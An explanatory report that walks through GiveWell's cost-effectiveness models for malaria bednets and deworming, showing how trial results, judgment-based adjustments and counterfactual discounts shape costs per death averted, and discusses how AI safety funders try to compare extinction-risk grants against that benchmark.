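# GiveWell's Cost-Effectiveness Method as a Benchmark for AI Safety Models

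## What GiveWell does and why AI safety is measured against it

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that looks for the charitable programs that save or improve the most lives per dollar and directs donors' money to them. Most of that money goes to health programs in poor countries, such as bednets, malaria medicine, vaccination, and vitamin A for small children. To choose among programs, GiveWell builds cost-effectiveness analyses, which are models that divide the good it expects from a program by the program's cost.

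AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Some of the people who fund or study it build similar cost-effectiveness models and compare their results with GiveWell's. The comparison is awkward because no trial can measure whether a research grant prevented human extinction, whereas researchers can count how many children die with and without bednets.

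### What GiveWell funds, and on what scale

Between February 2025 and January 2026 GiveWell raised $616 million and directed $427 million to programs in 32 countries, as GiveWell (2026) reported in its annual metrics. It estimates that these programs will save 86,000 lives, a figure that covers only the grants whose main purpose was to reduce deaths. (A total of $418 million for the same year also circulates. That is the sum of GiveWell's own 131 grants, and it leaves out donations that people gave to particular charities.)

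GiveWell expects far more in 2026. It had committed over $400 million by July, when GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) forecast about $1 billion or more for the whole year, and it repeated that forecast in September. Its research team has grown from 38 people to 79 in two years, and its grants have grown too. *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes the largest so far, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for 92 million bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell thinks that half of those nets would not otherwise reach anyone, and that the grant will avert roughly 67,000 deaths.

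Much of the new money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. In November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced a further sum that brings the three-year total to $4.5 billion.

### How far GiveWell trusts its own numbers

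GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness analyses "the single most important input into our grant recommendations". In the same statement, updated in September 2026, it calls the numbers "extremely rough" and warns readers against taking them literally. Rough numbers are still useful to GiveWell because it uses them mainly to judge whether a program clears its funding bar, the minimum value per dollar it will pay for. It also uses them to find large differences between programs and to make its staff think through everything that bears on a grant. Ranking programs that have already cleared the bar is not their main purpose. When two organizations come out close together, GiveWell relies heavily on other factors, such as their track records.

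GiveWell (2021) says its models omit some considerations, such as an organization's ability to cope with unexpected events and the value of delaying a decision to keep options open. It also rounds its published costs per life saved up to the nearest $500, because it does not believe its models are precise enough to show smaller differences.

GiveWell also relies on judgment, as a grant in Cameroon shows. Childs (2026), in *How one organization is trying to close the funding gap*, followed the decision for NPR, which GiveWell supports financially. A medical charity there had lost its funding from USAID, the American foreign aid agency that the Trump administration dismantled. Two GiveWell researchers reviewing the spreadsheet questioned a child death rate that looked implausibly high. The area was a conflict zone, many of the patients were refugees who did not return for checkups, and GiveWell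 could not send independent researchers to verify the figures. Instead, a GiveWell employee found the director of a hospital where the charity provided some of the staff. He said the charity's departure would be a catastrophe, though he was not a neutral source because his hospital depended on it. His account persuaded GiveWell that the figures were probably close to the truth, and it approved $1.9 million. Childs presents the case as an exception to GiveWell's slow, data-heavy routine, but it shows that GiveWell will act on a model with weak evidence when delay could do serious harm.

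### The chain from cost to value

Each of these models follows the same chain: cost, people reached, effect per person, adjustments, value of the outcome, value per dollar.

GiveWell's *How We Work* (2023) describes the first steps of a cost-effectiveness estimate. An analyst estimates the cost of reaching one person, how severe the problem is among the people reached (such as how many children would otherwise die), and how much of that burden the program removes. Because of the second factor, a cheap treatment can still cost a lot per life saved. GiveWell estimates that a year of vitamin A costs about $2 per child, but that saving a life with it costs about $3,500. The program must reach about 1,750 children to save one life because nearly all of them would have survived without the supplement.

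GiveWell looks first to randomized trials to estimate a treatment's effect. In these trials, researchers decide by lottery who receives the treatment and who does not. With enough participants, the two groups are similar in everything except the treatment, so a difference in deaths between them is very probably due to the treatment.

GiveWell then adjusts the estimate. An internal validity adjustment discounts it for the chance that the measured effect differs from the true effect in the people studied. An external validity adjustment corrects for differences between the studied setting and the one the grant will fund. A counterfactual adjustment corrects for what would have happened without the grant, including what other funders would have paid for. GiveWell also adds small percentage corrections for side effects, such as drug resistance and herd immunity (GiveWell, 2017).

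In the last step, GiveWell measures the outcome in units of value, where one unit is the value of doubling one very poor person's consumption for a year. The number of units GiveWell assigns to an outcome, such as averting a death at a given age, is that outcome's moral weight.

Suppose a charity asks for $1 million to give children a preventive medicine. All the figures in this table are invented.

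| Link | Assumption | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and people reached | $5 per child | 200,000 children |
| Burden | 5 in 1,000 would die this year | 1,000 deaths |
| Effect | 25% fewer deaths in a trial | 250 deaths averted |
| Internal validity adjustment | × 0.8 | 200 |
| External validity adjustment | × 0.9 | 180 |
| Counterfactual adjustment | × 0.9 | 162 |
| Moral weight | 100 units per death averted | 16,200 units |
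| Value per dollar | 16,200 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.0162 units |

The program averts a death for about $6,200. GiveWell compares programs with giving cash to very poor people, which produces about 0.003 units of value per dollar. The program is 5.4 times as cost-effective as cash, below the current funding bar of 6 times. Removing the 10 percent external validity adjustment, on the ground that the new site closely resembles the one in the trial, raises deaths averted to 180 and brings the program exactly to the bar. The decision on a million-dollar grant therefore depends on a 10 percent judgment, which a reader who took 5.4 as a measurement would miss.

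### What AI safety money is meant to buy

AI safety funders pay for technical research, policy work and the training of new researchers. *Our Giving*, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, cites the technical research group FAR AI, which deliberately attacks AI models to expose their weaknesses and develops techniques that use access to the models' internal workings. Policy groups work on laws, standards and agreements between governments. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes MATS, a training program that takes around 100 scholars a year, admits 4–7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full time in AI safety and security.

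In the models, scholars and papers matter only as means of lowering existential risk, which is the probability of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Extinction is easier to quantify than the other catastrophes because the number of deaths is everyone alive.

The models then calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. A grant with a 50% chance of averting 100 deaths and a 50% chance of averting none has an expected value of 50 deaths averted. Similarly, in a world of about eight billion people, work that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million averts about 8,000 deaths in expectation.

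The bednet figures are also expected values, but a survey can check them. Across millions of households, the number of deaths that nets avert should be close to the forecast if the inputs are right. The 8,000 figure averages a great many possible outcomes in which the grant changes nothing and a very few in which it saves everyone, so no one will ever observe 8,000 survivors.

MATS can count its scholars as exactly as a charity counts its mosquito nets. Trials link nets to deaths averted, but no trial links training a researcher to the probability of extinction, so the modeler has to estimate that link some other way.

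### Who makes the comparison

Coefficient Giving has the most money at stake. It grew out of a project called GiveWell Labs, was later named Open Philanthropy, and is on track to give away $2 billion this year, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. It pays for both bednets and AI safety research, and a view about AI affects how fast it pays for the bednets. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives one secondary reason for spending sooner, which is that advanced AI, if it goes well, could make the world so much richer that global health giving matters less later. Coefficient Giving will also donate to bednets any equity it receives from investments in AI and biosecurity companies, so that it keeps no financial interest that might compromise its AI policy work, according to the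 Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

Individual donors face the same choice with less help. Davis, in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, complains that no body like GiveWell compares global health with animal welfare, let alone with AI risk, and that people often divide their money by intuition. His organization, Rethink Priorities, builds models that score such causes side by side. He argues that donors who refuse to model the choice still make it, but with hidden assumptions. The number of such donors will probably grow. The blogger Zvi, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, expects a great deal of new philanthropic money, some of it for AI risk, from people who can sell shares when the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

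### Three meanings of "benchmark"

When people call GiveWell a benchmark for AI safety, they may mean a standard for how to estimate cost-effectiveness, a common unit for comparing results, or an alternative use of the same money. An AI safety model can do well on one of these benchmarks and badly on another.

GiveWell sets a standard for how to build an estimate. It publishes its model, gives a reason for each input, states how it discounts the evidence, and checks the results later. It has begun to review grants two or three years after making them. Before the large grant in the Congo, it compared its predictions with a national malaria survey and commissioned interviews to confirm that earlier nets had arrived. An AI safety modeler can easily copy the open spreadsheet and the explicit discounts. Checking the results is harder, because it is unclear what observation, two or three years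 later, would show that an estimate of reduced extinction risk had been too high.

GiveWell uses "benchmark" in the narrower sense of a common unit. Its benchmark is the value per dollar of giving cash to the very poor, and it expresses the value of all its programs as multiples of that. Comparing AI safety work with these programs requires converting a small change in the probability of extinction into the same unit, and the assumptions behind that conversion may alone determine the result. One such assumption is whose lives count. Davis points out that the long-term future could contain trillions of lives, and a model that includes them will give a very different multiple from one that counts only people now alive.

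Converting between units of impact is difficult even for funders that work closely together. Coefficient Giving uses its own units for global health and wellbeing, a portfolio separate from its AI safety work. Its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes an exercise in which Coefficient Giving and GiveWell assessed samples of each other's grants. Their estimates differed by a factor of 1.11 on average for GiveWell's grants, which mostly deliver well-studied services, and by a factor of about three for Coefficient Giving's riskier policy and research grants. GiveWell puts less weight on the exercise because it thinks estimates for speculative work depend heavily on assumptions that are very hard to determine. AI safety grants are more speculative than either sample, so estimates for them would probably differ by more than a factor of three.

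A donor ultimately cares whether the next dollar would do more good in AI safety than in the grant it would otherwise fund. GiveWell gives the hypothetical case of a net charity that can save 200 lives with its first $1 million, at $5,000 each, and 250 more with another $2 million, at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700, but a donor who arrives after the first million would pay $8,000 per life saved. An AI safety estimate also has to be marginal, so dividing what the whole field achieves by what it spends is not enough.

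GiveWell lowered its funding bar this year from 8 times its benchmark to 6, so the weakest grant it will make now needs to do only three quarters as much good per dollar as before. In *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, the founder of the advisory firm Ultra Philanthropy treats the drop as a reason to look beyond GiveWell's list, and discloses that he sells help with doing so. He still has a point, because every alternative, including AI safety, now has a lower bar to clear.

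Whether the two causes compete for money depends on the donor. When Coefficient Giving announced its $1 billion for 2026, Dalva, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the decision bad, partly because of his concern about AI. He became much less opposed after hearing that the money might not come out of other causes, and Coefficient Giving says it is also rapidly expanding its AI work. For a donor with a fixed sum to give this year, the causes do compete, because any money given to one can't go to the other.

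## Bednets: from randomized trials to a cost per death averted

Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, about 70% of them children under five in Africa, according to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*. The mosquitoes that spread it do much of their biting while people sleep. An insecticide-treated bednet keeps them off the sleeper and kills or repels them. Randomized trials have measured how many child deaths such nets prevent. GiveWell's cost per death averted starts from those trials, but it also depends on surveys, statistical models and a good deal of judgment.

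### What the trials found

*Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria* (Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler, 2018), a Cochrane systematic review, pooled 23 randomized trials run between 1987 and 2001. Twelve of the trials compared treated nets (or, in a few places, treated curtains) with no nets. Nine of those twelve were in Africa, and the others were in Cambodia, Myanmar and Pakistan. GiveWell uses only these twelve because a family that misses a distribution is more likely to have no net than an untreated one.

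Five of the twelve trials, with 200,833 participants, counted how many children died of any cause. The death rate was 17% lower with nets, a rate ratio of 0.83. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, runs from 0.77 to 0.89, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. About 33 of every 1,000 children died each year without nets and about 27 with them, which works out to 5.6 deaths averted a year per 1,000 children protected.

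One trial in Kenya carries 66% of the statistical weight in the pooled figure, and another carries 6%. Trials in Ghana and Burkina Faso supply nearly all the rest, while a small trial in Myanmar contributes 0.1%. The four African trials agree fairly well, with reductions between 15% and 30%, although the Burkina Faso result alone is consistent with no effect. Pryce and colleagues rate the evidence on deaths as high-certainty. They did not lower the rating to account for the spread of insecticide-resistant mosquitoes, because nobody knows how much resistance matters.

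Five trials counted malaria cases, and only one of them also counted deaths. Two took place in Kenya and the others in Sierra Leone, Ivory Coast and Cambodia. They found 45% fewer cases among people who were offered nets. GiveWell builds its model on this 45%, even though the 17% figure is for deaths, the outcome it cares about.

### Why the model starts from malaria cases

GiveWell estimates how many children malaria kills now in the area it is considering, then applies the proportional effect of nets on malaria deaths. Multiplying the 5.6 deaths per 1,000 by the number of children a charity protects today would be simpler, but the 5.6 depends on how many children were dying in those villages in the 1990s, and of what. If nets halve malaria deaths, total child deaths fall by 20% where malaria causes 40% of them, and by 5% where it causes 10%. The proportional effect on malaria deaths should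 carry over better from one place and decade to another.

By GiveWell's method, nets in Uganda avert about 3.3 deaths for every 1,000 children protected for a year. Using the 5.6 from the trials would raise the estimated number of lives saved by 70%. This understates the gap because the 5.6 covers all children who were offered nets, including some who never slept under them.

The method requires an extra assumption. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) assumes that nets reduce malaria deaths by the same percentage as malaria cases. This would be wrong if nets mostly prevented mild cases that would never have killed anyone. In support of the assumption, GiveWell points out that severe episodes fell by 44% in the trials, almost exactly as much as ordinary ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only two trials measured severe episodes, one of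 them, in Kenya, has over 99% of the weight, and the confidence interval is wide (18% to 62%). Still, the separate finding that child deaths fell makes it very unlikely that nets prevent only mild malaria.

The trials are also more than twenty years old. GiveWell recently tested whether nets still save lives in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where provinces hold their net campaigns at different times. It used household survey data from 2023–24 to compare children born in the year after a campaign with children born just before it. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that mortality was 16% lower among the children born after, but the confidence interval includes zero, running from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3. GiveWell's model implies a fall of at most about 14% for those areas. The agreement is encouraging, though such an imprecise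 result would also have agreed with a much smaller effect. GiveWell has paid an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and was still reviewing the results in August 2026.

### A million dollars of nets in Uganda

GiveWell has published its net model for Uganda, as of December 2023, except for the breakdown of the cost per net. The table follows $1 million through the model and gives the basis for each row. "Monitoring" covers follow-up surveys, cost records and field tests.

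| Row | Uganda | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per net delivered | $4.25 | Monitoring and expected prices |
| Share of nets in use | 63% | Trials (70%), then judgment (−10%) |
| People under each net | 1.8 | Monitoring, then judgment (−6%) |
| Share of users under five | 17% | Population data |
| **Children under five protected** | **about 45,000** | Calculation |
| Years of protection per net | 2.0 | Monitoring, with judgments about wear |
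| Fall in malaria cases among people offered nets | 45% | Trials |
| Fall among people who use them | 64% | Trials (45% ÷ 70%) |
| Insecticide resistance | −11% | Monitoring, with judgments |
| Internal validity adjustment | −5% | Judgment |
| External validity adjustment | −5% | Judgment |
| **Fall in malaria deaths among users** | **51%** | Calculation; judgment that deaths fall like cases |
| Yearly risk of a direct malaria death, under five | 0.24% | Surveys, through a statistical model |
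| Indirect deaths per direct death | 0.75 | Judgment |
| Yearly risk without a net, direct and indirect | 0.64% | Calculation, using survey data on net use |
| **Deaths averted under five** | **294** | Calculation |
| Deaths averted at five and over | 70 | Statistical model, then judgment (−20%) |
| Income gain per childhood case averted | 0.6% | Historical studies (2.15%), then judgment |
| Additional benefits and downsides | +38% | Judgment |
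| Problems at the charity | −4% | Judgment |
| Other funders' behavior | −32% | Judgment |
| **Cost per death averted** | **about $5,000** | Calculation |

A net costs $4.25, but protecting one young child costs about $22. It takes about five nets, because some go unused and most of the people who sleep under the others are older. The net price is one of the more solid inputs but also one of the least open, because GiveWell may not publish the expected purchase prices. Publishing them could weaken the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) in its negotiations with manufacturers.

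GiveWell takes the usage rate from the trials, where about 70% of nets were in use, and lowers it by a tenth because a national campaign cannot visit homes to encourage people to use their nets, as some of the trial teams did. The tenth is a guess, and an error in it would change the final estimate. An error in the 70% would have little effect, because the model divides by it to turn the effect of being offered a net into the effect of using one, then multiplies by it to find how many people use nets, and the two steps nearly cancel.

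Net distribution campaigns usually come every three years, but the trials that measured malaria cases lasted about one year on average, so GiveWell has to estimate how fast nets wear out. Based on 11 monitoring studies of one common brand, it credits a net of that brand with 0.98 years of protection in its first year, 0.77 in its second and 0.52 in its third, or 2.27 years in all. It lowers the average to 2.0 years to account for cheaper brands and for usable old nets that families throw away when new ones arrive.

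These fractions measure protection relative to the nets in the original trials, which reported little about the condition of their nets. GiveWell guesses that the trial nets suffered a third less damage than modern ones, partly because some trial teams taught families to look after them. It also guesses that families discard half of their usable old nets. In newer data from the DRC, the share of infants sleeping under a net fell from more than 80% just after a campaign to about 50% two years later. GiveWell predicts about 20% after three years.

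Since the trials, mosquitoes have become more resistant to pyrethroids, the standard insecticides for nets. Field workers measure this by catching wild mosquitoes, exposing them to a fixed dose and counting how many die. In Uganda, the standard insecticide kills 38% as many mosquitoes as GiveWell assumes it did at the time of the trials. GiveWell attributes 73% of a net's protection to the insecticide and 27% to the physical barrier, which resistance doesn't affect. A standard net in Uganda today therefore works 55% as well as a net in the trials (0.73 × 0.38 + 0.27).

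That would have been a large loss, but AMF planned to buy nets with an additive, piperonyl butoxide, that restores most of the insecticide's effect. GiveWell estimates that these nets lose only 4% of their effect in the 82% of Uganda where the additive works and 45% elsewhere, which averages to the 11% in the table. The calculation uses measured test results but assumes that protection falls linearly as the insecticide kills fewer mosquitoes, and an insecticide that no longer kills mosquitoes may still drive them away.

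The internal validity adjustment lowers the estimate by another 5%. GiveWell has no specific complaint about the trials, but it expects published studies to overstate effects more often than they understate them. By contrast, it cut the effect from the vitamin A trials by 26%, because those trials are old and imply a somewhat implausible effect. The external validity adjustment is also only 5%, because resistance, usage and wear are adjusted for separately. Together, the adjustments for external validity, resistance and usage lower the estimate by about 24% to account for differences between the trials and a modern campaign, before any allowance for wear.

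**Deaths from malaria, direct and indirect.** The baseline risk of 0.24% a year comes from the Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates deaths by cause for every country. In rural Africa, few children die with a doctor present to record the cause, so the project fills the gaps with a statistical model. GiveWell has not examined all of the model's assumptions.

A child weakened by malaria may die of malnutrition or another infection, and the death then appears in the statistics under that other cause. GiveWell adds 0.75 such indirect deaths for every direct one. It arrived at this number by weighing several imperfect clues. Comparing the fall in deaths with the fall in cases in the old trials implies up to 1.5 indirect deaths, but children's general health was worse then, and the trials probably took place where malaria was unusually bad. Malaria experts told GiveWell that 0.5 to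 1 is the accepted range. For water chlorination, which prevents a different set of infections, GiveWell's own analysis gives 2.7. The figure of 0.75 sits in the middle of what the experts said, and GiveWell calls it highly uncertain. (In GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, a report on a deliberate attack on its own analyses, it later said that it had fixed implausible assumptions about indirect deaths.)

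Including indirect deaths raises the risk to 0.41%. That is an average over all Ugandan children, about 70% of whom already slept under nets, but GiveWell wants the risk *m* for a child without one. Nets cut that risk by 51%, so the average is *m* × (1 − 0.70 × 0.51), or about 0.64*m*. Setting this equal to 0.41% gives an *m* of 0.64%.

The 45,000 children are each protected for two years, which gives about 89,000 child-years after rounding. At a risk of 0.64% a year, about 570 of them would die without nets. Nets prevent 51% of those deaths, or 294. At this point in the calculation, the cost is $3,400 per death averted.

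In Uganda, malaria kills about three people aged five or over for every ten children under five. Nobody has good data on how well nets protect this older group. GiveWell assumes nets are 80% as effective for them as for young children, because older people go to bed later and may use nets less.

The income row is based on two studies of malaria eradication campaigns, by Bleakley (2010) in the United States and Latin America and by Cutler and colleagues (2010) in India. Both compared people born before and after a campaign, in areas that had started with high and low rates of malaria. Their results imply that avoiding one case in childhood raises adult income by about 2%. GiveWell reduces this by 60% because the evidence is old and not randomized, by a further quarter because the studies found gains only for men, and by another tenth because nets reduce lingering infections less than eradication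 did. This leaves a gain of 0.6% over a working life of 40 years. The gain per person is small, but the $1 million prevents about 80,000 childhood cases, so higher income makes up 32% of the benefits in the model. GiveWell says it is nervous that so much of the estimated benefit rests on such speculative evidence.

**Other funders.** The US President's Malaria Initiative and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pay for most net campaigns. If one of them would have bought the nets anyway, GiveWell's money only frees that donor to buy something else. GiveWell puts the chance of this at 20% to 60%, depending on the country and campaign. For Uganda, its counterfactual adjustment is −32%, with a range of −58% to −14%. This is the largest discount GiveWell applies to the program as a whole.

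After this discount, GiveWell reports a final cost of about $5,000 per death averted. Dividing $3,400 by the corrections for the charity (0.96) and for other funders (0.68) gives about $5,200, so the reported figure probably counts only children under five, not the 70 older people. The program is 15.5 times the benchmark when the estimate includes those people, the income gains and the additional benefits (such as savings on treatment), and counts a child's death averted as 116 units of value.

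### The newer estimate for Nigeria

GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, which explains a $96 million grant from December 2024, gives a more recent calculation for four Nigerian states. It arrives at almost the same multiple of the benchmark in a different way.

| Row | Uganda, 2023 | Nigeria, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $22.15 | $20.20 |
| Children who would have slept under a net anyway | no separate row | 22% |
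| Years of protection | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Yearly malaria mortality under five | 0.64% | 0.68% |
| Fall in malaria deaths | 51% | 55% |
| Cost per death averted under five, before later adjustments | $3,400 | $5,875 |
| Share of benefits from deaths averted under five | 59% | 50% |
| Additional benefits and downsides | +38% | +53% |
| Other funders' behavior | −32% | −15% |
| Multiple of the benchmark | 15.5 | 15 |

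Averting a child's death costs far more in the Nigerian estimate than in the Ugandan one, for two reasons. GiveWell now subtracts the children who would have gotten a net elsewhere, which the Uganda model didn't do. And the Nigerian grant mainly shortens the gap between campaigns, from roughly 48–55 months to 40, so many of the new nets replace old ones that still give some protection.

Three other changes offset this loss. Older people count for more, GiveWell credits the program with larger additional benefits, and it thinks other donors were less likely to have paid for the program. All three changes depend heavily on judgment. The same pattern appears in a grant for Nigeria's Ondo State, where GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* starts from about $6,300 per child death averted and ends at 16 times the benchmark.

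GiveWell's headline costs per life saved, about $4,300 for Nigeria and about $5,000 for Uganda, are also hard to compare. The Nigeria figure can be reached only by counting older people among the lives saved. For children alone, the same corrections for the charity and other funders raise Nigeria's cost from $5,875 to about $7,200, well above Uganda's $5,200.

GiveWell also makes a counterfactual adjustment to its Nigerian estimate, to account for the chance that the campaigns would have received other funding. Its staff estimated that chance at 20% after talking to the national and state malaria programs and to officials at both large donors, and checking whether those donors had spent less on malaria where AMF was active. The adjustment lowers the estimate by 15% rather than 20%, because money that GiveWell displaces still does some good. GiveWell puts the Global Fund's average program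 at about five times the benchmark. Without any displacement, the Nigerian nets would be at about 17.6 times the benchmark, and an average weighted 80% to 17.6 and 20% to five is about 15.

No survey can check the 20%, because nobody can observe the campaign that would have happened without the grant. The figure can also go out of date quickly. The President's Malaria Initiative was the donor behind these Nigerian campaigns, and the US government cut its funding within a year of the grant. The cuts presumably made it less likely that anyone else would have bought the nets, so GiveWell's discount may have been too large.

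### How far the judgments move the result

Malaria mortality is the most uncertain row in both countries, although GiveWell did not set it by judgment alone. For each input, GiveWell's staff give a subjective range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the true value. Varying malaria mortality across its range moves the result from 8 to 21 times the benchmark in Uganda and from 7 to 22 times in Nigeria. The data sources for malaria mortality conflict, and GiveWell says it does not deeply understand why. For the 2024 grant, it combined the Global Burden of Disease figures with United Nations estimates and a few surveys, which raised its estimate of malaria deaths by 14% in Nigeria and by 72% in Chad.

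More data can narrow the uncertainty in that row. For the DRC, GiveWell compared its estimate that malaria contributes to 56% of child deaths with a study in Sierra Leone that took post-mortem tissue samples and found malaria in the chain of causes for 43%. GiveWell called the two figures broadly similar. They differ by 13 percentage points and come from different countries, but the comparison makes a several-fold error unlikely.

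The rows based on judgment have no such check, or only a loose one. Four of them matter most in Uganda: indirect deaths, income gains, additional benefits and other funders. The table below shows the result with all four at the cautious end of their ranges, then at the generous end. The range for indirect deaths, 0.5 to 1, comes from the experts. The others are GiveWell's own (a gain of 0.3% to 0.9% in income, 26% to 51% for additional benefits, and −58% to −14% for other funders). The other rows are unchanged. The last line of the table keeps GiveWell's discounts but removes indirect deaths, income gains and additional benefits.

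| Uganda | Cost per death averted under five | Multiple of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's best guesses | $5,200 | 15.5 |
| Four judgments at the cautious end | $9,800 | 6.5 |
| Four judgments at the generous end | $3,600 | 27 |
| No indirect deaths, income gains or additional benefits | $9,100 | 4.4 |

The four judgments can change the cost per death averted by a factor of nearly three and the multiple of the benchmark by a factor of four. The multiple changes more because income gains and additional benefits raise the program's value without preventing any deaths among children under five. The four judgments are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the cautious and generous lines are closer to outer limits than to likely results.

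At the cautious end of the range, nets in Uganda would still just clear the current funding bar of 6. They would fall below it if the benefits estimated by judgment were removed entirely, but the evidence doesn't justify removing them all, since malaria certainly contributes to some deaths that the statistics assign to other causes. Even without those benefits, the cost per child's death averted stays below $10,000 because of the price of a net, the number of people who sleep under it and the 45% fall in malaria cases.

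## Deworming: how one contested long-term result is discounted

The case for deworming rests mostly on one experiment in Kenya, which found higher incomes up to 20 years after children took deworming pills. GiveWell thinks the true effect is much smaller than the measured one, so it takes 87% off. By comparison, it takes 5% off the effect measured in the bednet trials to allow for doubts about the trials themselves. Even with the 87% discount, GiveWell recommended deworming for years because treating a child costs so little.

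Deworming pills kill parasitic worms that live in the gut or, in the disease schistosomiasis, in blood vessels. The pills are safe, and testing costs more than treatment, so programs usually treat every child in a school without testing. GiveWell's *Combination Deworming* (2013, updated 2025) puts the cost at around $0.50 per treatment. Worms rarely kill, so almost all the value in GiveWell's model comes from the possibility that dewormed children earn more as adults.

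### The Kenyan school trial

In 1998 a nonprofit began deworming pupils at 75 primary schools in Busia, a farming district in western Kenya. It couldn't afford to start everywhere at once, so the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer divided the schools into three groups of 25. They listed the schools by area and enrollment and put every third one in the same group, a method that GiveWell considers close to random. The groups started treatment in 1998, 1999 and 2001. Pupils in the first two groups, who count as the treatment group, were scheduled to receive an average of 2.41 more years of deworming than those in the third.

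Miguel and Kremer reported in 2004 that absence from school fell by about a quarter, but test scores did not improve. Epidemiologists re-analyzed the data in 2015 and disputed parts of the attendance result, in a debate known as the worm wars. GiveWell's case for deworming depends on what happened to the pupils later.

Starting in 2003, researchers tracked about 7,500 of them, including those who moved to other parts of Kenya or abroad. Baird and colleagues (2016) found that after ten years the treatment group worked more and its wage earners earned about 20% more, largely because more of them had manufacturing jobs. But a quarter of the sample was still in school, and the survey did not measure consumption.

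*Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) added surveys at 15 and 20 years. The last round reached 84% of the surviving sample, with similar rates in both groups. The table gives the results in 2017 dollars, adjusted for Kenyan prices, with confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Yearly outcome | Years after treatment | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
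|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption per person | 15 and 20 | +$305 (14%) | −$7 to +$617 |
| Household consumption per person | 20 only | +$199 (10%) | −$56 to +$454 |
| Individual earnings | 10, 15 and 20 | +$80 (6.5%) | −$69 to +$229 |
| Consumption, pupils over 12 in 1998 | 15 and 20 | +$886 (46%) | +$449 to +$1,323 |
| Consumption, pupils 12 or younger | 15 and 20 | −$179 (−8%) | −$542 to +$184 |

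All three results for the full sample are positive, but their confidence intervals include zero, which Hamory and colleagues list among the study's limitations. The whole gain in consumption comes from the older pupils. Before the last survey, the researchers predicted that the age difference would nearly disappear by then, but it did not. They suggest possible explanations, such as the extra 0.45 years of schooling that older pupils gained, but women gained more schooling than men and showed smaller economic benefits. The shift into manufacturing had vanished by the last survey.

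Some of the other evidence supports a real effect. In 2001, a randomly chosen half of the early schools asked parents to pay part of the cost, and the share of pupils taking the pills fell from 75% to 18%. Pupils at these schools generally had worse outcomes later, as one would expect if deworming helps. Pupils assigned more years of treatment also had larger gains in consumption.

The original researchers ran the follow-ups themselves, and Kremer once sat on the board of Deworm the World, a program that GiveWell funds. But they specified their main outcomes before analyzing the 20-year data, and they have published the data, so others can check the work. Nobody has repeated the experiment elsewhere and followed the children for 20 years.

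### Little sign of better health or schooling

If deworming raises adult income, it presumably does so by making children healthier or better at learning. But the Cochrane review (Taylor-Robinson and colleagues, 2015) and the Campbell review (Welch and colleagues, 2017), which each pooled many trials of programs against intestinal worms, found no effect on height, cognition or school performance.

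Defenders of deworming reply that these reviews left out relevant studies. Croke and colleagues, including Miguel and Kremer, pooled more trials and found statistically significant gains in weight, height and arm circumference. GiveWell's adviser David Roodman compared three reviews and concluded that their estimates converge on a weight gain of about 0.1 kg. So the disagreement is largely about whether the trials can distinguish a small gain from none. Even a real gain of 0.1 kg would hardly explain a 14% rise in consumption.

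Another reply is that most children in these trials carried too few worms to benefit much. By contrast, over 90% of the Kenyan pupils had worms, and more than a third had moderate or heavy infections. Roodman found that the later income gains were largest in the parts of the district where heavy infections were most common. This is only weak support for the argument, because Baird and colleagues had tested whether the benefit varied with local infection levels and found no significant difference, though their sample was rather small for this test.

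### From an income gain to value per dollar

GiveWell pools the earnings and consumption results from all the follow-ups into one effect, 0.109 on a logarithmic scale, or about 11.5% more income. It then takes these steps.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on income in the trial | 0.109 | Trial |
| Replicability adjustment | × 0.13 | Judgment, using other studies |
| **Effect that GiveWell believes** | **0.014 (1.4%)** | Calculation |
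| Delay before the gain starts | 8 years | Typical age at starting work |
| Duration of the gain | 40 years | Trial to year 20, then assumption |
| Discount rate | 4% a year | Judgment |
| **Lifetime gain from one year of treatment** | **0.115** | Calculation |
| Worm burden adjustment | Always a reduction, varies by place | Surveys and judgment |
| Cost per treatment | About $0.50 | Program costs |

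The replicability adjustment is the share of the measured effect that GiveWell would expect to find if the trial were repeated perfectly under the same conditions. The worm burden adjustment then corrects for the lighter infections of children in today's programs. The Kenyan trial began during a strong El Niño, when flooding probably spread the worms. GiveWell's *Summary of 2020 Worm Burden Model* explains how it measures the difference. For each area, GiveWell adds the share of people who had moderate infections before any treatment to four times the share who had heavy ones, and compares the total with the same figure for the Kenyan trial.

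The choice of method strongly affects the estimate. Until 2020 GiveWell compared average egg counts. When it switched to the new method and newer data, its estimate for the deworming charity END Fund rose from 4.8 to 10.5 times cash, and its estimate for Sightsavers rose from 7.2 to 11.2, even though there was no new evidence about income.

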